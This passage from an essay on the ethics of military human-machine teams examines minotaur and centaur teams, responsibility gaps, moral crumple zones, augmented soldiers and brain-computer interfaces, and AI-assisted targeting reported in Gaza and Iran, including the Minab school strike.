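Sparrow and Henschke also expect machines' advice to become orders in practice. The U.S. Army has asked companies for software that detects targets and acts as a "digital battlefield assistant" in soldiers' headsets. Such an assistant may start as an adviser, but automation bias makes soldiers reluctant to contradict it. If it usually detects more than they do, ignoring it also puts their comrades at risk. Eventually a soldier who disregards the advice looks negligent, and the advice has the force of an order although nobody decided that it should. Faster combat adds to this pressure by leaving less time to question the advice. Sparrow and Henschke think that minotaurs (teams in which machines direct humans) will beat centaurs (teams in which humans direct machines), so armies that want to win will adopt them.

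Uncrewed aircraft are the weakest case for the technical part of the argument, as Sparrow and Henschke recognise, because a drone in open sky does not have to climb stairs or lift a shell. If machines can do both the thinking and the flying, the pilot becomes unnecessary rather than subordinate, though ground crews still have to load and repair the aircraft. But the argument about advice applies fully to pilots. A drone whose sensors have a longer range than the fighter's will often have more data about a contact than the pilot does, and a pilot who keeps overruling it will have to explain why.

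Sparrow and Henschke also suspect that the Phalanx and C-RAM are already minotaurs, because their operators are unlikely to overrule them. This stretches the idea too far. An operator who never overrules a gun has become redundant, but isn't taking orders from it. Software directs people when it gives them a destination or a task, as it does in the warehouse. The difference matters ethically because software that commands a squad may send soldiers to their deaths, while a redundant operator faces no extra risk.

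That possibility troubles Sparrow and Henschke most. A machine cannot respect people as ends in themselves, as Immanuel Kant required, and may treat them as mere tools. In republican political thought, people are unfree if they live under arbitrary power, and a machine that cannot give or answer reasons seems to hold such power. Sparrow and Henschke concede that human generals also sacrifice soldiers' lives, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They are left with an intuition that putting people under a machine's command treats the machine as more important. They weigh this against a strong practical case for a minotaur force, which might prevent deaths from friendly fire and win a just war sooner.

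Their comparison with human command leaves out that a soldier can ask an officer to explain an order and has a duty to refuse one that is plainly unlawful. When a machine's advice has the effect of an order, there is no officer to explain it or stand trial for giving it, and the soldier was always formally free to ignore it.

Sparrow and Henschke also conclude that if it is wrong to let machines give people orders, it is hard to see how it could be right to let machines kill people, which is awkward for armies already using autonomous weapons. They accept that whether a team is a minotaur or a centaur depends on where one draws its boundary. An infantry squad led by software is a minotaur, but if a human captain commands several such squads, the company is a centaur.

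### When nobody can say who decided

Both images assume that one partner leads. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, rejects that assumption in a policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). Bode argues that a decision made with AI has "distributed agency", meaning that the ability to choose and act arises from the way the person and the software interact, rather than belonging to either alone.

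Handing a task to a machine changes the person's work, often for the worse. A pilot who used to search the sky now monitors a program that searches it, and people are bad at monitoring. Military planners usually think otherwise. A British concept note from 2018 divides work according to what people and machines each do best, as if both would stay the same afterwards. Bode cites long-standing criticism of this approach.

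Suppose a drone's software shows a pilot three contacts out of forty and ranks one of them first. The pilot looks at that one and approves an attack. The pilot made a real choice, but only among the options on the screen. The software's ranking determined which contacts the pilot never considered, even though software doesn't make choices in the ordinary sense. Even with a complete record of what happened, there is no good answer to whether the pilot or the software picked the target. Programmers, the workers who labelled the training images and the people in those images also influenced the ranking. Bode and Nadibaidze, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, point out that all this human work is invisible by the time somebody uses the system.

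Bode places such interactions on a spectrum, from those that leave most room for human agency to those that favour the machine. An interaction can move along this spectrum while the formal roles stay the same. For example, a pilot may question half of a drone's suggestions in the first week, then approve every one within a second after thirty uneventful flights. Bode wants armed forces to map these practices, watch where they are moving, and decide which shifts they can accept. A shift towards the machine may matter far more when the machine proposes targets than when it sorts data.

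Bode notes that international law needs human beings to hold accountable, and a court can't hold the interaction between people and machines responsible. But an investigator or a court can still find someone responsible even if nobody can be said to have made the decision. Somebody chose to show three contacts instead of forty, somebody set the time allowed for approval, and somebody let the squadron fly on after its pilots had stopped checking. An inquiry that follows Bode would therefore examine the display, the training and weeks of earlier approvals as well as the last ten seconds.

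Everyone involved could avoid responsibility by blaming the interaction between human and machine. A company could say its software only gave advice, while the pilot claims to have relied on it. Bode does not intend this and insists that people must remain able to exercise their own agency. But the account describes how decisions arise without giving a rule for assigning blame.

### The responsibility gap

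Other philosophers had already asked whether anyone could be blamed at all. Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn, whether or not they are weapons. Robert Sparrow, later one of the two authors of the minotaur article, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over it.
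2. Machines that learn, or that choose their own targets, sometimes cause harm that neither their makers nor their users could foresee or control.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold the makers or users responsible for that harm.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. So nobody is responsible.
6. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
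7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias stopped at the fifth step and thought that society would have to give up such machines or live with the gap. Sparrow added the last two steps. Hardly anyone disputes that the fourth premise holds for current machines, so most objections are to the first two premises or the inference to the third.

The argument for a responsibility gap was aimed at machines that act alone. In a human-machine team, the gap depends on how much foresight and control a person's approval adds. A pilot who approves each shot seems to close the gap, but not if the pilot has no time or means to check the software's claim, because the approval then adds neither.

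### Commanders who take a known risk

An officer who fires into fog knows that somebody might be hit, even without knowing who. According to this reply, commanders are responsible for the kind of error they knowingly risked, even if they did not foresee the particular error.

Some invented figures show how much foresight depends on rank. Suppose tests find that once in 2,000 engagements a drone's software mistakes a civilian aircraft for an enemy and nobody notices in time. A pilot who handles four engagements has about a 0.2% chance of such an error. The chance of at least one is about 18% over a squadron's 400 engagements and about 86% over an air force's 4,000. The pilot would have little reason to expect the error, but the officials who bought the fleet could foresee it. They also controlled whether to accept the risk, test further or restrict where the drones may shoot, so the second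 premise is false for them.

The reply has two limits. First, recklessness may not be enough for a war crime, so a commander may deserve blame that no criminal court can impose. Second, a commander who took a small, well-understood risk for good reasons has done nothing wrong, even if a civilian died. Ordinary artillery also causes such deaths, and people call them accidents rather than evidence of a responsibility gap. Defenders of the gap have to explain why a machine's mistake is different. Their best explanation is that an autonomous weapon selects the person it hits, while nobody selects the victim of a stray shell. That difference is real, but it is not obvious that it means someone must be to blame.

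### Responsibility shared among many people

Unlike a debt, blame doesn't have to shrink for each person when several people share it. If two technicians both skip a missile safety check that either could have done, and the missile kills someone, each is fully to blame and can't use the other's presence as an excuse.

This matters for CCAs because so many people contribute to them, though the number of contributors does not excuse anyone who was careless. The U.S. Air Force announced in June 2026 that it would draw mission software from six vendors, so one company's program may fly another's aircraft using sensor data processed by a third.

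Sharing responsibility can still leave nobody to blame if nobody was careless. For example, six companies might each deliver a component that meets its specification, with a fault that appears only when two of the components run together. The practical remedy is to make a named official responsible for testing the combination before anyone flies it. That official can then be blamed if the testing is neglected, so some of the apparent gap in responsibility exists only because nobody was given the job.

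### Machines under supervision

The philosopher of technology Sven Nyholm thinks that talk of responsibility gaps wrongly assumes that machines act independently of people. In the abstract of *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he grants that self-driving cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but says they exercise it in collaborations where people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do, which leaves much less room for such gaps. According to *Instrumental Robots*, he defines supervised agency as pursuing a goal by means of representations and under certain rules, while some authority can stop the machine or take over.

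The description fits the October flight well. The F-22 pilot set the task, the Fury carried it out, and nobody would say that the Fury acted on its own initiative. The description fits much less well for a radar-hunting drone that nobody can recall, and it fits a CCA only while the radio link works and the pilot has attention to spare.

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, accepts that such machines may not act alone but thinks the worry remains. Many people are often involved without obviously collaborating. A programmer in California and a pilot over the Pacific may never have heard of each other, and it can be unclear how to divide responsibility between them. *Instrumental Robots* criticises the idea of collaboration for a different reason, arguing that people use these machines as instruments rather than act together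 with them. Blame often falls on the same person under either description, since someone who supervises a machine as a partner and someone who uses it as a tool both have to answer for it.

The main strength of Nyholm's view is that it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims there is a responsibility gap. They should first look for the people who could have stopped the machine, changed its instructions or refused to switch it on. The "tracing" condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires that at least one of those people also understood the machine.

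### What the state still owes

None of these arguments removes state responsibility, which does not depend on anyone's guilt or on whether a pilot, a program or both chose the target. Other governments can hold the state to account and victims' families can claim reparation, at least in principle.

But it does little about the gap that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, which concerns individuals. Sparrow and Henschke imagine parents who want to know whom to blame for the death of a child whom a machine sent into battle. They suspect that the law will assign responsibility to someone further up the chain of command, whether or not that person is morally responsible. A legislature could pass such a rule, but if the first premise is true, deciding in advance who will be blamed does not make the blame fair.

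### Blame for the nearest person

The opposite danger is that someone is blamed unfairly. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators and pilots had to make sense of confusing automated systems within minutes or less. The Patriot's tactical director in the F/A-18 case came close to the same position, but escaped the reprimand that an Army board had recommended.

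Bode expects people in the loop to remain the main moral decision-makers on paper, even when they have little real agency. The Air Force says the decision to release a weapon from a CCA rests "exclusively" with a human operator. This promise reassures the public that no robot will kill by itself, but it also makes the operator responsible for accidents before the aircraft has entered service. That is appropriate if the operator has a clear picture of the situation and enough time to decide. Otherwise, the operator becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for outcomes they had little power to control.

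A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can exist in the same case. Even when nobody can fairly be blamed, the public and the military service still want a culprit, and the person who pressed the button is the easiest to find.

### One mistaken strike

Suppose a fighter pilot is patrolling a coast with two drones. The squadron commander allows the drones to shoot at any aircraft that the software rates as hostile with at least 95% confidence, provided the pilot approves. One drone detects a small twin-engined plane flying low without a transponder signal. The pilot, who is dodging a missile, sees a red symbol, the figure 96% and a fifteen-second countdown, and presses "approve". The plane is an air ambulance with a broken transponder, and all seven people aboard die.

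Investigators find that the manufacturer had tested the software almost entirely over open sea, with few civilian aircraft nearby. The commander had read a warning about this in the test report, but the pilot had never seen it.

| View | Who decided? | Who should answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | The pilot | The pilot, but only if there was a real chance to judge |
| Minotaur (Sparrow and Henschke) | The software, in effect | In law, probably someone up the chain of command |
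| Distributed agency (Bode) | No single person or machine | Not settled by the theory; look at who set the threshold and the countdown |
| Responsibility gap | The software, if the approval was empty | Nobody, if nobody could have foreseen the error |
| Known risk | Does not matter | The commander, who had read the warning |
| Shared responsibility | Several people | The commander and any negligent tester, each in full |
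| Supervised agency (Nyholm) | People and drone together | The people who were able to supervise it, above all the commander |
| State responsibility | Does not matter | The state, if its forces neglected feasible precautions |
| Moral crumple zone | Mostly the system around the pilot | Not the pilot, who will probably get the blame anyway |

The views differ more about who made the decision than about who should be held responsible. Under most of them, the commander is responsible, because the warning made this kind of error foreseeable and the commander could have kept the drones away from the coast. The exception is the centaur view, which, taken at face value, makes the pilot responsible. That conclusion is convenient for an armed service that advertises its drones as centaurs.

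The views diverge further when the facts change slightly. If the pilot had had two minutes and a camera image showing a red cross on the fuselage, the pilot would plainly be to blame, and calling the pilot a crumple zone would be an excuse. If the drone had fired without the pilot's approval, within limits the pilot set at take-off, the pilot's responsibility would depend largely on whether the pilot knew that ambulances used that route.

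The hardest version of the case has no warning. Suppose the tests had covered busy coasts, the error rate was very low, and the commander had checked the civilian flight plans. Seven people still died, though nobody was careless. On Sparrow's 2007 argument, this is a responsibility gap and a reason not to use the weapon. On the known-risk reply, it is a tragic accident, like a shell that falls short. Nyholm would still look for a supervisor, but would find one who had supervised properly. More facts about the strike would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether somebody must answer for every death in war that looks wrongful.

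In the last variation, the drone only finds the plane, and its software directs the pilot to turn, close in and fire the fighter's own missile. This is a pure minotaur team, and the software controls more of the attack than before. But because the pilot fires the missile by hand, a court would find it easier to hold the pilot responsible.

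## Augmented soldiers and humanlike robots

A pilot who presses a button to fire a missile has clearly acted. If an implant fired the missile when it detected a certain pattern in the pilot's brain, a court would have no physical movement to consider and would have to ask whether the pattern amounted to a decision. Nobody has publicly fielded such a weapon, but France already has ethical guidance that would apply to one.

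### What the French committee allows and forbids

In January 2020 the French armed forces ministry asked its Defence Ethics Committee, a panel of soldiers and civilians, for advice on augmented soldiers. The committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) covers only measures that cross the "body barrier", such as drugs, vaccines, surgery and implants. It excludes virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons that work without an implant. One committee member told Philosophie Magazine (2021) that an exoskeleton was not fundamentally different from other equipment, though this could change if armies connected it to other augmentations.

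The committee accepts augmentation in principle and wants research to stay open so that France does not fall behind. The minister, Florence Parly, said that invasive changes were not in the army's current plans but that "not everyone has our scruples", The Independent reported. In War on the Rocks, a committee member later said the opinion draws a line between acceptable, non-invasive practices and unacceptable ones such as genetic engineering. The opinion is more permissive than this, as it deals mainly with invasive measures and allows many of them.

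| Example | Committee's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and malaria drugs | Commanders may make them compulsory | They protect against a health risk |
| Slow-release caffeine | The soldier must consent | A refusal does not endanger the operation |
| Implant that controls an armed drone | Possible, after medical and legal checks | It counts as a "method of warfare" |
| Drug that removes fear, compassion or doubt | Forbidden if it weakens the controlled use of force | The soldier may stop judging proportionality or the lawfulness of orders |
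| Artificial arm that is also a weapon and cannot come off | Forbidden | The soldier could not return to civilian life |
| Genetic modification | Forbidden | French civil law bars it, and military need is no excuse |

Augmentation generally requires the soldier's consent, but the high command may override this in situations it has formally defined. The committee saw no need to override consent for caffeine, since 37% of French air force pilots in the 2011 Libya operation took none, despite flying at night. Even when commanders order an augmentation, soldiers must be told the risks.

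A soldier's consent may still mean little. The committee warns of "implicit coercion" by comrades and superiors, yet it also recommends that soldiers doing the same job in a unit generally have the same augmentation. Anyone who refuses an implant under that policy holds up the whole unit or has to leave it.

Reversibility is a goal rather than a requirement, because nobody can guarantee that a body will return to its earlier state. The firm requirement is that the soldier can go back to civilian life. This is sensible, since a small scar is permanent but harmless, while a drug can leave the body within a day and the addiction can remain. The fear that armed forces cannot undo their choices is literal here. A ministry can withdraw a targeting program by order, but removing an implant requires another operation. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR primer (Mantellassi and Madziwa,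 2025), lists the return to a "non-enhanced" state among the effects that researchers still need to understand.

The most important prohibition for human control is on any cognitive augmentation that would affect a soldier's free will in firing. The committee does not define free will, but the rule can't cover every influence on the brain, because even caffeine changes how a tired soldier decides, probably for the better. A workable test would be whether the soldier can still notice a reason to hold fire and act on it. This test resembles the theory of responsibility behind the "tracking" condition.

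### A different standard for weapons

A year later, the Defence Ethics Committee was much less strict about machines. Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) supported France's decision to renounce "lethal autonomous weapon systems", but defined these as weapons that can change their own rules of operation and go beyond the mission their commanders set. It called a weapon that stays within its mission "partially autonomous", and allowed commanders who have assessed the situation to let such a weapon identify and attack targets within limits of time and space. Many of these would be autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, so France has renounced far less than the wording suggests.

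Together, the opinions forbid a device that interferes with a soldier's decision to fire, but permit a machine to fire without any soldier deciding on that particular shot. This is defensible because a commander who activates a machine within tight limits has made a judgement and can answer for it, whereas the device would damage the judgement itself. Implanting such a device in the commander would undermine both safeguards.

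Both opinions also left out the screens and headsets soldiers use to see a battle. A headset that made civilians harder to notice could affect a soldier's shot as much as an implant could, but the 2020 red line would not apply to it because it does not cross the skin. The committee recognised that such equipment might alter a soldier's discernment, and the Defence Ethics Committee later wrote a separate opinion on the soldier's digital environment.

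### How a machine reads a brain signal

A brain-computer interface turns activity in the nervous system into commands for a device. Neurons produce small electrical signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) can pick these up without surgery, using electrodes on the scalp, but the skull blurs them. Electrodes on or inside the brain record them more precisely.

Software then filters out interference, for instance from blinking, and searches for patterns. In a typical calibration, the user repeatedly imagines moving the left or right hand while the program learns which pattern goes with which instruction. In use, the program makes a statistical guess about which instruction the latest signal most resembles, rather than reading the user's thoughts, and sends a command if the match is close enough. Some interfaces also send information to the brain by stimulating it.

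Military demonstrations so far have been limited. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, tested a system in which a camera and radar collected images for a person wearing an EEG cap. The cap was used to detect the P300, a brain response that can show someone has registered a change before they are aware of it. According to *The Ultimate Human-Machine Fusion?*, the combination detected almost all changes and did better than people or machines alone. According to AVweb's *Brain Waves Control Drones, With DARPA Tech*, DARPA's researchers also reported that a person with an implant could pilot several aircraft at once and receive signals back from them. Earlier trials had used virtual aircraft.

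Devices that need no surgery remain much cruder. In 2018 DARPA wanted a four-year project to produce a two-way interface that could work with uncrewed vehicles (Defense News, *DARPA wants to connect human brains and machines*, 2018). In August 2026 it was still looking for a non-invasive device precise enough to replace surgical electrodes (The Sociable, 2026). The U.S. Air Force has a more modest $1.2 million project to find out whether headphones with electrodes can track how mentally fit personnel are (Sternstein, *AI-powered military neurotech*, 2026).

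In September 2026, the start-up NeuroDoctrine had an operator in Manchester fly three small drones using an EEG headband. Calibration takes about six hours per person. The company advertises 98% accuracy and says one operator can control more than 500 systems. It has published no test data (Nexithon Technologies, *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty*, 2026).

Researchers disagree about how close these interfaces are to battlefield use. The introduction to *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) states that countries such as the United States and China are field-testing them. Mantellassi and Madziwa write that military work is at a very early stage and largely confined to laboratories in a few countries. The public demonstrations fit the second view better, although secret programmes may be further ahead. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider it speculative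 that commanders could steer a soldier's emotions or behaviour through an implant. Direct communication between two brains exists only as a proof of concept.

### Firing before the soldier has decided

Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, imagines a soldier who opens fire by picturing a hand pushing a button. Suppose this soldier sees a man on a roof holding a long object, which is in fact a pipe, and pictures pushing the button while still deciding whether to shoot. The decoder has learned to recognise the imagined movement, which is the same whether the soldier is rehearsing the shot or choosing it, so the weapon fires.

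Even at the advertised figure of 98%, this would be hard to prevent. If a decoder checked the signal once a second and wrongly detected a command in 2% of checks, it would produce 72 false commands in an hour when the soldier never wanted to fire. Requiring three matches in a row would reduce this to about one false command every 35 hours if the errors were unrelated. But a soldier considering a shot may picture it for several seconds, so the errors would cluster when the weapon is pointing at someone. The extra checks would also reduce the speed that makes the device attractive.

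A device that stimulates the brain creates a less visible problem. An implant might raise a soldier's alertness whenever software rates a figure as hostile. The soldier suddenly feels sure that the man is dangerous, decides to shoot, and later sincerely reports the decision as their own. In human-machine teams without a bodily link, a pilot could at least compare a red symbol with other evidence, but a feeling of certainty gives no indication of its source. Mantellassi and Madziwa note that operators may be unable to tell the device's input from their own thoughts, and that an attacker could feed it false signals. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, fears that these interfaces would weaken their users' autonomy and pull human reasoning towards the logic of the algorithm.

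### Can existing criminal law cope?

One reply is that courts have long dealt with accidents, mistakes and impaired judgement. The Defence Ethics Committee stresses that French soldiers remain subject to the criminal liability rules of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. These rules generally require that a person meant to act and either meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

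On that test, the soldier whose decoder fired too early did not commit a war crime, any more than a soldier whose rifle goes off in a fall. But a soldier who had seen the decoder misfire in training and still kept it armed above a crowded market would be reckless, and a national court might convict that soldier of a lesser offence even if recklessness is not enough for a war crime. The soldier with the false feeling of certainty made a mistake of fact, which is a defence if it means the soldier lacked the required intent.

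The treaty's rule on intoxication can excuse people who were too intoxicated to understand or control what they did, but not if they became intoxicated voluntarily and disregarded the risk of committing a crime. By analogy, a soldier who chose to switch on an implant known to distort judgement would have a weak excuse. A soldier ordered to wear it would have a stronger one, and prosecutors would look at the commander instead. The soldier's consent therefore matters for blame as well as for medical ethics.

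This reply mostly works, because the law has a category for each case. But it does not guarantee that anyone is guilty, and it leaves a serious problem of proof. The decoder's log would show that a signal had crossed a threshold, but not whether the soldier had decided to fire, and the soldier might not know either. Chatham House's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) recommended studying how such interfaces affect the mental element of war crimes. A simpler precaution would be to let the implant steer the drone but require the soldier to fire by hand. This would add little delay and leave clearer evidence of a decision, though it would not show whether the device had influenced that decision.

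The rules on surrender raise a similar difficulty. An enemy who captures a pilot may not know that an implant still links the pilot to an armed drone. *A cyborg soldier is a soldier like any other* argues that the usual protection for soldiers who are out of the fight still applies to such a pilot, and that the problem is recognising that a pilot is in this position.

### Robots in human form

Engineers can also blur the line between soldier and machine by giving a weapon a human shape. In a 2025 PLA Daily article, Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang called for "ethical and legal research" on military humanoid robots. According to Dang's *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*, they described these robots as "the most humanlike weapons to date". They warned that using them on a large scale could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths, followed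 by legal charges and moral condemnation. They also said that armed humanoids "clearly violate" the first of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

The newspaper did not give the writers' affiliations, so the article is weak evidence of official policy. It is still notable because *Human enhancement with Chinese characteristics* (Vogl, 2025) found no ethical position on AI in China's 2019 defence strategy, which predicted "intelligent warfare".

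The article's reasons have little to do with human form. A Harpy drone would equally violate Asimov's law. Whether a weapon kills indiscriminately depends on its sensors, software and users, not on whether it has legs or rotors. A remote-controlled humanoid might look more disturbing than a quadcopter that picks its own targets, but it would leave more of the decision to a person.

Human form affects where a weapon can go. Stairs, doors and vehicles suit human bodies, so a capable humanoid could search an apartment block, the kind of place the ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons out of. Such a robot would also weaken Sparrow and Henschke's prediction that machines will direct human soldiers, because the prediction assumes that robots remain bad at physical work.

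A robot's humanlike body can also mislead people. A frightened civilian might plead with it or try to explain themselves, expecting it to understand. An army could disguise a robot as a civilian to get close to enemy troops. The law already prohibits pretending to be a civilian in order to kill, but after one such attack, soldiers might start to suspect that real civilians are machines.

A robot's appearance might also affect whom people blame. The Defence Ethics Committee avoided humanlike terms for weapons because words such as "intelligent" obscure the fact that people write the rules behind the software. A face and hands could obscure this even more, although a humanlike appearance raised trust only slightly in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment.

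## Target lists made by software in Gaza and Iran

The military software that has drawn the most serious accusations recommends people and buildings for attack. Officially, an officer approves each target before a separate crew carries out the strike. Critics say that in Gaza, and later in Iran, the officer's approval became a formality.

### How Lavender and the Gospel reportedly work

Two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described two such systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings, while Lavender "marks people", as Common Dreams put it. The report on the Gospel came out in November 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) then described the second system, using accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers.

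According to these officers, Lavender analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned features typical of fighters the army already knew in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and searched for them in everyone else. A 2021 book on human-machine teams gave examples of such features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Abraham identified the book's pseudonymous author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Lavender gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold the army set became a potential target.

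Each of these features is weak evidence on its own. A militant's cousin may belong to the same family chat group, and the war forced most people in Gaza to change address.

For a suspected junior fighter, the reported path from score to strike had five steps:

1. Lavender marked a man as a suspected member of an armed group.
2. An officer approved him as a target, often after checking only that he was male.
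3. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked him and alerted the military when he came home, often to his family, as The Conversation reported.
4. Staff chose an unguided bomb, and another program estimated how many civilians were in the house.
5. An aircraft bombed the house, sometimes when the man was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

IMEMC lists the last two steps and adds that the estimates of civilians were inaccurate. Lavender's errors occur at the first step. The later steps depend on what commanders allowed, so families would still have been in the houses even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate.

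Less is public about the Gospel's inputs. It reportedly generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

### What Israel acknowledges and what it denies

The best evidence about the Gospel comes from the Israeli military. In November 2023 it wrote on its website that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. It said the software gave a recommendation to a researcher, with the aim that the researcher's own identification would match it. Aviv Kochavi, who led the armed forces until January 2023, said in an interview that a targeting "machine" had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in the past.

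The detailed claims about Lavender depend on anonymous testimony from six officers with first-hand experience of the system. Outsiders cannot check the officers' positions or motives, or how typical their units were. The military rejected the central claim. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its "information management tools" help analysts gather and study intelligence. In a longer version of the statement in the Guardian, it called the system a database for cross-referencing sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

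A 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University counts against the broadest reading of this denial. In it, a colonel from Unit 8200 who gave only the first name Yoav described using machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of armed groups from data on known members. The Guardian reported on a recording of the talk a week after Abraham's article. The claim that the military had software for ranking people as suspected militants is therefore well supported. The talk does not show how officers used Lavender two years later, or how long they looked at each name.

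Because of later reporting, the army's higher limit on civilian deaths is better established than anything about Lavender's accuracy. According to Nordot, Abraham's sources said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level Hamas member, and up to 100 for a commander. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and more than 100 interviews, found that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said that it had kept to the law.

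### Twenty seconds per person

Lavender had at one stage marked 37,000 people, about 10% of them in error, according to intelligence sources cited by Global Player. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the army did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence.

At 20 seconds per name, reviewing all 37,000 names would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. With an error rate of 10%, 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. Assuming reviewers caught one error in five, they would remove 740 of them and leave 2,960.

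That assumption is probably generous. Checking whether the target is male misses every man the software marked by mistake and can catch only wrongly marked women and girls. Reviewers could catch one error in five this way only if women and girls made up at least a fifth of the people marked by mistake.

A slower review would not have been beyond a large army:

| Invented review of 37,000 names | Total time | Time for 50 officers | Wrong names left |
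|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each, catches one error in five | 206 hours | About half a working day | 2,960 |
| 10 minutes each, catches four errors in five | 6,167 hours | About 15 working days | 740 |

Even ten minutes may be far too little time to judge from raw intelligence whether somebody is a fighter. But if reviews normally took 20 seconds, the army did not have to work that fast to get through the names.

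Israel's denial puts all three reported figures in dispute, but Israel gave no figures of its own in its statement. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own practice. The 10% reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. If the sample was 400, for example, sampling error alone would allow for between about 2,600 and 4,800 wrong names, and lowering the threshold afterwards would add more. The 3,700 figure is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

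### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Most of the published evidence about the use of AI in the campaign concerns American forces. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The software company Palantir built the system, which grew out of Project Maven and combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources on one screen.

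The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, roughly one every 86 seconds. Military planners prepare many targets long before a war, so this pace does not show that software chose them. Staff had to finish a lot of checking before the first day to strike that quickly.

The contribution of language models is less clear. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder wrote that Claude, working inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps other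 software identify points of interest. A point of interest may be a building that an analyst should look at, which is several steps short of a target. Palantir's technology chief said the Pentagon has since replaced Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

### The strike on a school in Minab

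On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified the victims by name and also counted at least 157 dead. Some earlier counts were as high as 175.

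The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that once belonged to the base. Satellite images indicate that walls separated the two by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received it, according to people briefed on the inquiry who are cited in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. An analyst had noticed the changes years earlier and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

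No public evidence supports many people's initial suspicion that an AI system mistook the school for a military building. The military label had once been correct, and people failed to update it. In March, former military officials blamed humans rather than AI in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Bloomberg reported in September that software had played a larger part, though not the one people had first suspected. People involved in an unpublished Pentagon review said that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Some staff had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Proposed target lists took minutes to prepare, compared with hours in earlier wars.

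The sources also described cuts to the staff who assess risks to civilians. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a blog post that summarises the investigation, reports that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person working nonstop for the first 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds per target, while ten people would have had more than 14 minutes. The team could have started well before the war, but nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. The blog's headline is misleading, because the review reportedly blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

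Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". That position is fair for a tool that displays what its customer enters, but less convincing for one that recommends targets, because users may reasonably assume that a recommended target has been checked in some way. The staff at Minab seem to have made that assumption, and volunteers showed similar overtrust in the automation-bias experiments.

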